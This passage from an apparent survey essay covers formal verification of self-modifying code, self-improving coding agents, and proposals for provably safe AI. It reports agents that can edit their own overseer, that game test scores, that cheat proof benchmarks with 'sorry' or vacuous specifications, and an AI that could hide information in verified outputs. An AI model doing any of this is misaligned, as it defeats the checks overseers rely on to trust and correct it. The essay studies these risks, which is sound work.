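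Both halves are true whatever formula produced r. If a supplier leaves out the first two lines and sends the formula 8 × (20 − t), the condition becomes 8 × (20 − t) ≤ 100 for every t, which cannot be proved because it is false at 5 degrees. For a loop, the supplier must also provide an invariant, because working backwards round the loop would otherwise never end.

If somebody alters the code in transit, the receiver will compute a different condition, and the old proof will normally fail. If the old proof still proves the new condition, the altered code is also safe. The receiver has to trust only its own checking software and the policy.

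Necula's main example was an assembly routine that sums the numbers in a list for a program written in ML. The policy required the routine to respect how ML arranges data in memory. The method accepted the routine after he had optimized it by hand.

### Rewrites that nobody has planned

Cai, Shao and Vaynberg's logic requires a description of every block of code that may appear at an address. Myreen's compiler can generate an unlimited number of programs, but they all consist of the eight patterns he had already proved correct. In both cases, people knew before the program ran what form the changes could take.

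An AI system that invents a new way of controlling the heater doesn't choose from such a list. It can supply a proof with each new design, as in proof-carrying code. This doesn't restrict the form of the design, but a person or a program has to find the proof, and experience with seL4 suggests that finding the invariants will be most of the work. Alternatively, the system's designers can prove a general theorem about whatever generates the designs. Individual designs then need no proof, but the theorem covers only what the generator guarantees for all of them.

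For a limit on power, the earlier proof about capped(f, t) already serves as the general theorem, provided the generator always applies the cap. A general theorem is much harder to prove if each new controller must keep the room at least as comfortable as the last. No simple cap enforces that, so a proof would have to show why the AI's method of inventing controllers always succeeds. For a system that learns by trial and error, there is probably no such explanation. If the AI rewrites the generator, the theorem no longer applies to the controllers it produces, so the new generator needs its own proof.

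A practical design would probably combine the two methods, using a general theorem for the few limits that must never fail and separate proofs for whatever else can be proved. Neither method depends on the language the AI writes its designs in.

### Functional and imperative languages compared

Helm was right that a functional style makes proofs easier. The seL4 team did most of its hard reasoning about a model in Haskell, and Myreen wrote his code generator as functions in HOL4's logic before a tool turned them into machine code. But the programs that ran were in C and machine code, and the proofs covered them too. An AI's builders could likewise design and reason about a program in a functional language without having to run it in that language.

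One reason not to run seL4 in Haskell is that a Haskell program needs a large run-time system, which manages memory and carries out the program's functions. Klein and colleagues noted that this system is much bigger than their kernel and would be hard to verify. It also pauses at unpredictable moments to recover unused memory, which is unacceptable in a kernel that must respond on time. Choosing a functional language can therefore shorten the proof about the program while adding a great deal of unverified code, much of it typically in C, to the trusted base. A verified compiler like CakeML's can reduce this problem, but it requires another large proof.

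Two other properties of a language seem to matter more. Its programs must have an exact formal meaning, because otherwise there is nothing definite to prove. The seL4 team formally defined a large part of C, down to the arrangement of bytes in memory, and Myreen had a formal definition of the x86 instructions he used. The language, or the rules its programmers follow, must also control what each piece of code may change. Haskell's types do this, but so do separation logic and a kernel that confines each program to its own memory. By this standard, restricted C would suit a self-modifying system better than unrestricted Scheme.

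## Self-improving coding agents (2025 and 2026), which test their changes instead of proving them

Today's systems that rewrite their own code do so without proofs. They are coding agents, each made up of a language model and an ordinary program that gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, and feeds back the results until the task is finished. The self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 rewrite this program and leave the model unchanged. They then test the new version on a set of problems and use its score to decide how much to build on it.

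### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from a small Python program that gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the company Anthropic. Each round went like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A high score raises a version's chances and having many children lowers them, but every version keeps some chance.
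2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. The child tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it tries another 140.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

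A child doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. The best agent's line of descent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. The original Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but only if it first proved that the loss would lead to a net gain later.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were ones a human programmer might make. One let the agent replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and another had it attempt a task several times and ask a model to choose the best attempt. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

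The model's weights, the tests and the rule for picking parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with the original agent making every edit, and the gains soon levelled off. When they removed the archive, so that the system always built on its latest version, a bad change made later improvements harder.

### Dropping the proof of benefit

Zhang and colleagues gave up proof because proving that a change to an AI system will be beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, even a tool that sounds useful, such as one for running tests, may help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on the model's training and the task.

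This is a good reason to abandon the Gödel machine's requirement of a proof that each rewrite increases expected reward, but not to abandon all proofs. The self-modifying heater only had to prove that a new formula kept to a limit, and coding agents have limits too, such as never writing outside their own folder. Proving that an agent keeps to such a limit wouldn't require any knowledge of the model's training. Zhang and colleagues instead imposed limits from outside by running each agent for a restricted time in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls what a program can reach. They also mention that an unmodifiable part could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it, which resembles the provable top layer MIRI had in mind.

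A test score acts as a specification, so like a specification, it can fail to capture what people intended. Zhang and colleagues also saw a variant score well without doing what they wanted.

### An agent that can edit its own overseer

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a similar system in Python at about the same time. It also keeps an archive, but the best version so far always makes the next change. "Best" means the highest utility:

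U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Here score is the share of the benchmark achieved, and cost and time are per problem. The formula caps the cost at $10 and the time at 300 seconds, and a run that reaches the time limit gets half the utility. An agent that solves half its problems at $2 and 120 seconds each has a utility of 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. A variant that solves 60% but costs $4 and takes 150 seconds per problem gets 0.575, so the system doesn't build on it.

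The starting program was more elaborate than Zhang and colleagues'. It included an overseer, a second language model that monitored the agent and could send it a message or stop it if it got stuck or strayed from the task. But the agent could rewrite the overseer's code, and the utility formula rewards keeping a strict overseer only where doing so saves time or money or raises the score.

The agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, without any change to the model's weights. The agent improved little on mathematics and science questions. The starting agent averaged 76% on these, although o3-mini, a model it could call, scored 87% and 79% on the two sets by itself. Robeyns and colleagues found that the agent often passed the question on to o3-mini, and they suspected that some of the agent's additions interrupted that model's reasoning.

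### Hyperagents, which rewrite the way they rewrite

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to turn test logs into a proposed feature. People had designed this procedure for coding, so it was of little use for anything else. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one Python program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program, including the meta agent itself. The first meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the code. In the main experiments, it could not change the model, the tests or the rule for picking parents.

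On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the earlier system's. The system also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, going from 0% to 71% on papers held out for the final test. The first agent scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would presumably score about 50%. A fairer comparison is with an existing program for reviewing papers, which scored 63%.

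Zhang, Zhao and colleagues got a better result from transferring the meta agent. They took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics, froze them, and had them improve a task agent for grading mathematics. After 50 rounds, grading accuracy had risen from 0% to 62%, whereas the original meta agent had produced no improvement. The transferred meta agents had developed methods that are useful in any subject, such as recording which changes had helped. But when the original meta agent could also rewrite itself and had 200 rounds, it reached 61%, against 64% for a transferred one, and this difference could easily be chance. The transfer saved time, but there's no good evidence that it raised the final accuracy.

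According to the notes from one run, version 64 predicted 61% of the decisions correctly. Two versions later, the system was accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy had dropped to 52%, so it rewrote the English instructions to the model, adding reasons for rejection and telling it to reject borderline papers. No proof tool could determine what that edit would do, because the instructions affect the system only through the model's response to them.

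Some other agents change themselves while working. According to the 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program as it runs, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools during a task. Flare's designers wanted a language for this kind of self-modification, but Python has turned out to be good enough.

### How much of a score is luck

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so an agent that solves half its tasks on average will solve more on some days than on others. If each of n tasks is an independent attempt with success rate p, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is

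√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a success rate of 50% and 60 tasks, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. Suppose that a system produces 80 variants, none better than the original. The highest of 80 scores lies on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate, so the top-scoring variant will appear to solve about 66% of the tasks, a 16-point improvement due entirely to chance.

That is close to the worst case. If every variant always solves 20 of the 60 tasks, never solves another 20 and has an even chance on each of the rest, the standard error is only 3.7 points and the luckiest variant gains about 9 points. But a variant may then win because it happens to suit the chosen tasks, and repeating the same tests won't reveal that.

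Testing the leaders on more tasks helps. Suppose the lucky variant then attempts 140 new tasks and solves half of them. Its score over all 200 tasks is about 55%, so most of the false improvement is gone. Some remains because the 60 lucky results still count.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench is too large to be luck, though luck may have contributed a few points. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it and 30.7% on the full set, a drop one would expect after choosing the top scorer. The noise is clearer in the results from Robeyns and colleagues, where successive versions solved 44%, 27%, 53% and 51% of the SWE-bench tasks. The headline figure of 53% is the highest of the run's 16 scores, but the rise from 17% is still far too large to be chance.

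A good average also gives very little information about rare disasters. If an agent does 200 tasks without deleting anyone's files, its risk of doing so could still plausibly be as high as 1.5% per task, far above the level MIRI called for in its argument for proof.

### Statistical guarantees in place of proofs

The Statistical Gödel Machine, proposed in October 2025, accepts a change only when the evidence for it is strong, and becomes stricter as the number of changes grows. Its designer sets a limit, such as 5%, on the total chance of accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and the system divides that limit among its decisions. In image recognition trials, it confirmed a real gain on one set of pictures and rejected an apparent gain on another.

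The cost of such a guarantee is easy to estimate. Let the old and new versions try the same n fresh tasks, and let d be the difference between their success rates. If the new version is really no better, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of measuring a gain of d or more is at most e^(−nd²/2). To keep this below α, one needs

n = 2 × ln(1/α) / d²

Detecting a gain of 5 points at an α of 5% takes about 2,400 tasks. If that 5% is split equally across 80 changes, each change needs about 5,900 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500. A gain of 30 points would need about 160. Tests can therefore show that a long series of rewrites has helped even when they can't show that any single rewrite did.

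The number of fresh tasks needed to test each change grows slowly with the number of changes, and even a million changes would need only about 13,400 tasks each. But the guarantee covers only average performance on tasks like the ones tested, so it does not settle Yudkowsky's worry about a million rewrites. A version that works better on average but does something catastrophic once in a million tasks would pass. The tasks also have to stay fresh, because an agent that has read the logs of its own results may have adapted to them.

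In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, use statistics instead to decide which version to build on. They found that a version's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44 for the measures used by the two systems of 2025, and 0.63 or more for theirs, which counts the tests passed by a version and all its descendants together. Suppose version A passes 30 of 60 tests and each of its two children passes 24, while version B passes 24 and each of its two children passes 36. A's family has passed 78 of 180 tests and B's has passed 96, so the system will usually prefer to build on B, even though A itself scores higher.

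Wang and colleagues proved that someone who knew the true long-term value of each version's family could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources, that only the final agent's performance matters, and that the tester can reset everything between trials. These assumptions exclude irreversible damage during trials, such as burnt-out wiring. Their system has to estimate the long-term value from the tests run so far, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its choices. It scored 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified and outperformed the earlier systems with less than half the computing time.

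### Why the language of the program matters less

The three systems described at the start of this section are all written in Python, which lets almost any routine change almost anything. Zhang and colleagues said they chose Python because it can express any computation, but so can Haskell, Scheme and C. The more important reason is probably that language models write Python well. Helm had hoped for a functional language because he expected the AI's behaviour to come from its code, but much of these agents' behaviour comes from the underlying language model.

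Zhang and colleagues ran the same two programs with three different models on SWE-bench:

| Program | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.0% | 23.0% | 19.0% |
| Best rewritten version | 50.0% | 33.0% | 59.5% |

Rewriting the program tripled the score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the program matters. But the same rewritten program scored from 33% to 59.5% depending on the model it used. Nobody could have predicted that difference by reading the Python, because it comes from the models' weights, the numbers that training produces.

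A proof about the program therefore has to treat the model as a function that might return any text. The kind of proof used for capped(f, t), which is safe whatever f is, still works here. One could prove that the program never sends the heater a command above 100 watts, or never runs a command that isn't on an approved list. A functional language or restricted C would make such proofs easier, and they would still hold if the model changed. They can't show whether the agent fixes the bug, or whether it uses its approved commands to do harm.

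### What people can prove about the weights

A neural network is also a program, and a simple one. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. Many networks then replace a negative result with zero. A network of two neurons that has learned to control the heater might compute

power(t) = 90 − 6 × max(0, t) + 2 × max(0, t − 2)

Suppose the temperature lies between −10 and 30 degrees. A quick way to bound the power is to bound each part separately. The first max is at least 0 and the second is at most 28, so the power is at most 90 + 2 × 28, or 146 watts. This fails to establish the limit of 100, because it combines a first part that needs a cold room with a second part that needs a hot one. Splitting the problem into cases fixes this:

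- Below 0 degrees, both parts are zero and the power is 90 watts.
- From 0 to 2 degrees, the power is 90 − 6t, which is at most 90.
- Above 2 degrees, the power is 86 − 4t, which is less than 78.

So the power never exceeds 90 watts. However, each neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check. Verification tools combine quick bounds with splitting and try to split only where they must, but the problem remains intractable in the worst case.

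In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of 300-neuron networks that produce advice for pilots on avoiding other aircraft. One property was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network's output is never "no conflict". This is a real safety requirement that covers a range of situations. Katz's team could state it because the network has only five inputs, such as distance and speed, each with a definite meaning.

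For larger networks, researchers mostly prove a narrower property called local robustness. They take one picture that the network classifies correctly and prove that no small change to its pixels, up to a fixed size, will alter the answer. The proof covers only that picture and its slightly changed versions. By the mid-2020s, tools could produce such proofs for many image classifiers with up to millions of weights, and for a few bigger ones if the permitted changes were very small.

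Verifying language models is much further out of reach. Many have billions of weights, and the largest published ones have hundreds of billions or more. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of transformers, the type of network behind language models, but only for tiny ones trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Before anyone could prove that a model's answers are honest or its advice is harmless, they would also have to define those properties as conditions on its input and output text.

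### AI that writes the code for its successors

The self-improving agents are research systems, and their models stay the same. At companies that train new models, AI now writes much of the code used to produce the next one. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

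Anthropic cautions that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures only quantity. Engineers still direct and review the work, and people are still better at choosing which problems to work on. The company says it hasn't reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without people.

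Changes here are accepted through testing and review. Engineers and a version of Claude check each proposed change for faults before it can go in. In a retrospective analysis, the Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. This is valuable because people had missed all of those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got past both kinds of reviewer. When the author and reviewer are versions of the same model, they can make the same mistakes, whereas a proof checker doesn't share the author's blind spots.

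In September Anthropic published a new measure that rates each kind of research task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, which means that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, it at least does large parts under close direction. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, full autonomy would mean finding a problem, working out a solution, testing it and putting it into use without human involvement, and Anthropic found no area of work where Claude does that.

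These percentages depend heavily on judgement, much of it Claude's. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how each type of work gets done, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level. Outsiders can't check the result. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that nearly all the evidence on this subject comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had also criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. That criticism doesn't apply directly to the new measure, but it is a reason to treat the company's figures about itself with care.

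Supervision has also changed. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, too many for people to watch. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks at the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These are run-time checks, like the invariants that Flare's interpreter would have enforced, and they can miss problems their designers didn't think to look for.

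Proofs about this code would suit some parts of the work, though they would reveal little about what a trained model will do. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude has to speed up a small training program that must still pass the same correctness checks. By April 2026, it was making the program about 52 times faster. Whether the fast program computes the same thing as the slow one is a precise question about code, so a proof could in principle replace the checks. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. For code with a clear specification, a proof checker could take over some of that reading if people or software could write the proofs fast enough.

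## Proofs written by AI and the safety proposals that rely on them (2023 to 2026)

People needed years to prove seL4 and Milawa correct, and they spent most of that time finding the proofs. If AI systems can find the proofs instead, verification takes much less human effort and the checker can stay the same. In 2005, Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that could choose the lemmas for proofs about its own code. By 2025, ordinary language models could choose lemmas for proofs about small programs.

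In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) based a safety proposal on this division of labour. In their proposal, AI systems may discover a good algorithm, write the code, and prove that the code meets its specification. People stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and no AI may write the proof checker. One checker for the proof language Metamath has only 300 lines of Python, so people can read all of it.

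Finding a proof is a search, and choosing good lemmas makes it much shorter. If a proof has 40 steps with two options at each, there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. If somebody guesses a lemma that the proof reaches halfway, the search splits into two searches of 20 steps each, with about two million candidates in total.

An AI that writes proofs can also be useful when most of its attempts fail, because a sound checker doesn't accept an invalid proof by chance. If one attempt out of 80 passes, that proof is valid, whereas the top score among 80 coding agents is partly due to luck.

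### How often AI systems succeed

Most of the recent tests use Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a language with its own verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. In both, the programmer states conditions that the code must satisfy and an automatic solver tries to prove them. If the solver fails, the programmer adds hints, such as loop invariants. In Lean, the programmer has to construct the proof more explicitly. *AlgoVeri* (2026) sets the same classical algorithms in all three and describes the main difficulty as a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus and a "search barrier" in Lean.

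Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published the largest benchmark so far in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). "Vericoding" is their word for having a language model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. In one task, the program must add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to have the right value. Each model got five attempts on most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

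| Language | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 44% |
| Lean | 6,368 | 27% |

These percentages count a task as solved if any of the models solved it. For Verus, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists GPT-5 at 30.9% and all the models together at 44.3%. The combined figure is still meaningful, since a user could run every model and keep whichever proof passes.

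The table exaggerates the differences between the languages. About 63% of the Lean tasks come from a source that has no Dafny or Verus version. On a smaller set of tasks that exists in all three languages, the models together solved 44.2% in Lean, above Lean's overall 27%.

Models do better when the program is already written and they only have to get it through the verifier. Bursuc and colleagues report that success on this task in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Their results are from September 2025, so current models would probably score higher on all of these tasks.

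However, most of the tasks require a single function, so the benchmark can't measure skill at finding invariants for a whole program, which much of the seL4 proof required.

Scores are also much lower when the AI has to produce the whole package, which VeriContest, a 2026 Rust benchmark, measures end to end. On its 687 LeetCode problems, GPT-5.5 scored 5.51% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.88% with one attempt per problem. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and reports 7.79% for its own system, VCG, which runs Opus 4.7 as a team of seven agents. The paper warns that the systems had different numbers of attempts and chances to repair mistakes. It also reports that leading models solve 60% to 90% of LeetCode-style problems when they only have to write code that passes tests.

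### Proofs of almost nothing

A verifier's acceptance rate can be misleading. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt Li and colleagues' 2025 system, in which a language model writes Dafny code and software translates it into Python. With Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs written for HumanEval, a set of simple coding problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

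Dafny had still proved something about these programs, such as that they finish, but not that they return the right answer, because nobody had stated what the right answer was. The prompt included examples of correct outputs, but in a form that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues object to summarizing the results of Li's system with the acceptance rate, but they don't blame the system for this gap.

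They also found that only 1.9% of programs had a postcondition that used a definition from the separate specification file. They acknowledge that this is a crude measure of quality. A good postcondition fails if it is written out in full next to the code, and a useless definition passes if the postcondition mentions its name.

The heater shows how a proof can be valid and worth very little. Suppose an AI writes both the controller and the specification:

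| Specification | A program that meets it |
|---|---|
| power(t) is a number | 8 × (20 − t), which gives 120 watts at 5 degrees |
| safe(power(t)), where safe(p) is true for every p | the same formula |
| power(t) ≤ 100 | 0 at every temperature |
| power(t) ≤ 100, and power(t) ≥ 50 at 10 degrees and below | 100 at every temperature, even in summer |
| the same, and power(t) = 0 at 20 degrees and above | max(0, min(100, 5 × (20 − t))) |

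The second specification allows exactly as much as the first, although its named safety condition makes it look stricter. The last one rules out the original formula, min(100, 5 × (20 − t)), because it returns −25 watts at 25 degrees. So a stronger specification can expose a mistake that the proof of a weaker one did not reveal.

VeriContest checks for weak specifications with Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. If the postcondition accepts 120 watts at 5 degrees, it is too weak. The check can also detect that power(t) ≤ 100 accepts 0 watts in a freezing room, but only if someone included that case. Every program from VCG had passed Dafny and referred to a definition in its specification, yet 11% to 15% failed tests that the system hadn't seen. Most evaluations don't report checks of this kind, although Vempaty and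 colleagues name VeriContest and Breen and colleagues' *AxDafny* (2026) as exceptions.

In the vericoding benchmark, the models couldn't change the specifications, but some specifications were weak anyway. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of those that a language model had translated from one language to another, and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. The models also tried to cheat, so the benchmark searches each answer for known tricks before counting it as a success. One such trick in Lean is to write "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof.

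All this matters more for a system that rewrites itself and benefits whenever a change passes. If it can write its own specifications, the easiest way to get a change accepted is to write a specification that requires very little. Fixing the specification in advance prevents this for the 100-watt limit. But if the controller adds a night mode, somebody has to write new requirements, because the old specification doesn't cover how warm the bedrooms should be. If people leave this to the AI, Muehlhauser's doubt about whether the specification captures what people care about applies again to every new feature.

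### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for the software that makes up powerful AI systems and for the hardware it runs on. Their proposal extends Necula's proof-carrying code. "Provably compliant hardware" would run only programs that came with a proof that they met the hardware's specification. A "provable contract" would make a device such as a drone or a DNA synthesizer check a formal rule before each action, and other contracts would control who could change the rules. If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its cryptographic keys.

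Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the code people finally deploy will not be neural networks, because it is too hard to prove things about learned weights. An AI could learn a task as a neural network, and then it or another AI could rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code with a proof. They argue that this needn't make the system slower, because the main advantage of neural networks is that they are easy to train. They admit that an AI might have to be as capable as people before it could express all its own knowledge as code, which could be too late. They therefore prefer to have other AI systems extract the knowledge by studying the network from outside. Researchers have done this for small networks, but they are far from being able to turn a large language model into readable code, and it may be impossible if what the model has learned doesn't reduce to anything simpler.

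A weaker version of the proposal avoids this problem. The AI remains a black box but has to supply a proof with each action it recommends, and a trusted device carries out only the actions whose proofs pass. Omohundro has since focused mostly on such "gatekeepers".

Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human-level ability. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. But the property may have a proof that is far too long for anyone to find, in which case the system is safe even though nobody can show it. The axioms may also leave out a fact that makes the system safe. For example, the uncapped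 heater formula is safe in the greenhouse that never gets cold, but its safety can't be proved unless the axioms describe the greenhouse. Their argument is a good reason to want proofs against a clever attacker, but it doesn't show that a system without a proof is unsafe.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a whole family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two well-known AI researchers. Each approach has three parts:

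- A world model describes what would happen as a result of each output from the AI.
- A safety specification states which of those results are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that an output meets the specification according to the world model, either for certain or with at least a stated probability.

The AI's outputs have to pass the verifier before they can affect the world, so nobody has to understand or prove anything about the AI itself. But the proof now relies on a model of the world, which the proof of the limit on the heater's power didn't require.

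ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has supported work of this kind since 2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started. Originally, one team of researchers was to build tools for modelling and proof, another was to train AI systems to use them, and a third was to try out the results in areas such as energy. A typical result would be a controller for part of an electricity grid, designed by an AI and installed only with a proof that it meets its specification in a model of the grid. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund specialized AI systems and decided to make the tools more broadly useful instead. This seems a sensible response to how quickly general-purpose models were improving at writing proofs.

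The proposals differ mainly in what the proof covers:

| Proposal | What the proof has to show | Model it relies on | What needs a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provably safe systems | Code and hardware obey their rules | Software, chips and possible attackers | The deployed system, or each action in the weaker version |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Results stay acceptable, perhaps with a stated probability | The AI's surroundings | The AI's outputs |
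| Safeguarded AI | A controller is safe in one area of use | That area, such as a power grid | The controller that the AI designs |

### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs of this kind won't protect against the most serious dangers of AI in the near future. He accepts that proofs about code are useful. For example, engineers used the verification tool PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But that guarantee covered only software bugs, not a defective transistor or the landing itself. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

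His main objection is that proofs are about symbols, and people have no complete set of rules for the physical world. Car makers have spent heavily on verification, but no self-driving car comes with a proof that it will never crash. He expects the best available guarantees to cover rough approximations of the world and hold for short periods.

The problem is worse for the most important dangers. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers that provably can't make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life, which was about the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated.

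Even a perfect model would need data about initial conditions. Google researchers took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up more than a million petabytes.

Dickson also thinks AI will help with proofs long before it helps much with modelling, and that an AI clever enough to solve the modelling problem would arrive too late to be useful as a precaution. He asks how anyone would know, without taking apart the machine in front of them, that it is the one the proof describes. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

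### Bounds instead of predictions

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the fullest reply. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, agrees that its guarantees are about a model and that models are never perfect. But she argues that the model must be correct but need not be exact. It can include cases that could never happen, as long as it also includes every case that could, because anything safe in all the cases it allows is also safe in the real one.

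Suppose the requirement is that the room never gets hotter than 30 degrees. An exact prediction would need to include every draught and every person in the room. A cautious model needs only three facts:

- An hour of heating warms the room by at most 3 degrees.
- The room doesn't warm up while the heater is off.
- The thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 degree.

The controller reads the thermometer once an hour and may turn on the heater only if the reading is 26 or below. In that case the room is at most 27 degrees, and an hour later it is at most 30. If the reading is higher, the heater stays off and the room gets no warmer. So a room that starts at 30 degrees or below never goes above 30, even if someone opens a window. The proof needs only one thermometer reading with a known error, rather than complete data about the room, so much of the objection about missing data doesn't apply.

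But the second fact is false on a sunny afternoon. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the real temperature with the model and hands control to a more cautious backup when they differ. This helps only if the backup can still do something useful once the model has failed. Here the monitor would detect the problem, but the only backup is to turn off the heater, which is already off.

Her answer to short-lived guarantees uses an arrangement called the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller that nobody understands works alongside a simple one that people trust. Before each step, the verifier checks that the simple controller could still bring the system to safety afterward. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately. Each proof covers only a few steps, but the system keeps renewing it, so the protection can last indefinitely. The κ-step proofs for tiling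 agents worked in a similar way. This approach suits a power grid or a vehicle that can stop safely, but not a system that publishes text, because no backup controller can make people forget what they have read.

Ammann again suggests a cautious bound for dangerous DNA. A verifier could reject every sequence for a virus whose proteins might help it enter a human cell, without having to simulate a whole body. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would miss harmful DNA inserted directly into a cell, a possibility Dickson had pointed out. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks proofs about the effects of DNA would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

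Omohundro's own answer is simpler and more convincing. He says that he and Tegmark meant for a board of biosafety experts, not a machine, to judge which DNA is harmful and list the permitted sequences. The proof would show only that the synthesizer can't make anything else. Researchers who want a new sequence would have to wait for the board, and the list could be wrong, but the proof would cover only software and hardware and would no longer depend on a model of the human body.

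Ammann proposes using cryptography and tamper-resistant chips to confirm that a machine is running the program a proof describes. People would then have to trust the chips, and she accepts that they would need good reasons to do so.

She also considers an AI that hides something harmful in a solution that passes the verifier. If 1,024 heater formulas all meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of hidden information. The strictest remedy is to demand a proof that only one solution exists, so that the AI can only give that solution or refuse. Few engineering problems have only one solution, so in practice designers would have to limit the number of hidden bits instead.

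Ammann recommends her approach for well-understood areas such as power grids and supply chains, but considers it unsuitable for chatbots and for anything that depends on how individual people behave. She and Dickson therefore agree about many particular cases and disagree mostly about how soon AI could make it practical to model more complicated systems.

### Which objections apply to code

Dickson's three main objections are much weaker against proofs about programs. A processor's designers decide what each instruction does, so an accurate model of it can exist, even if manuals are sometimes ambiguous. A program's initial state can also be known, since anyone with access to the computer can read its memory. And the guarantee lasts as long as the hardware behaves as the model describes.

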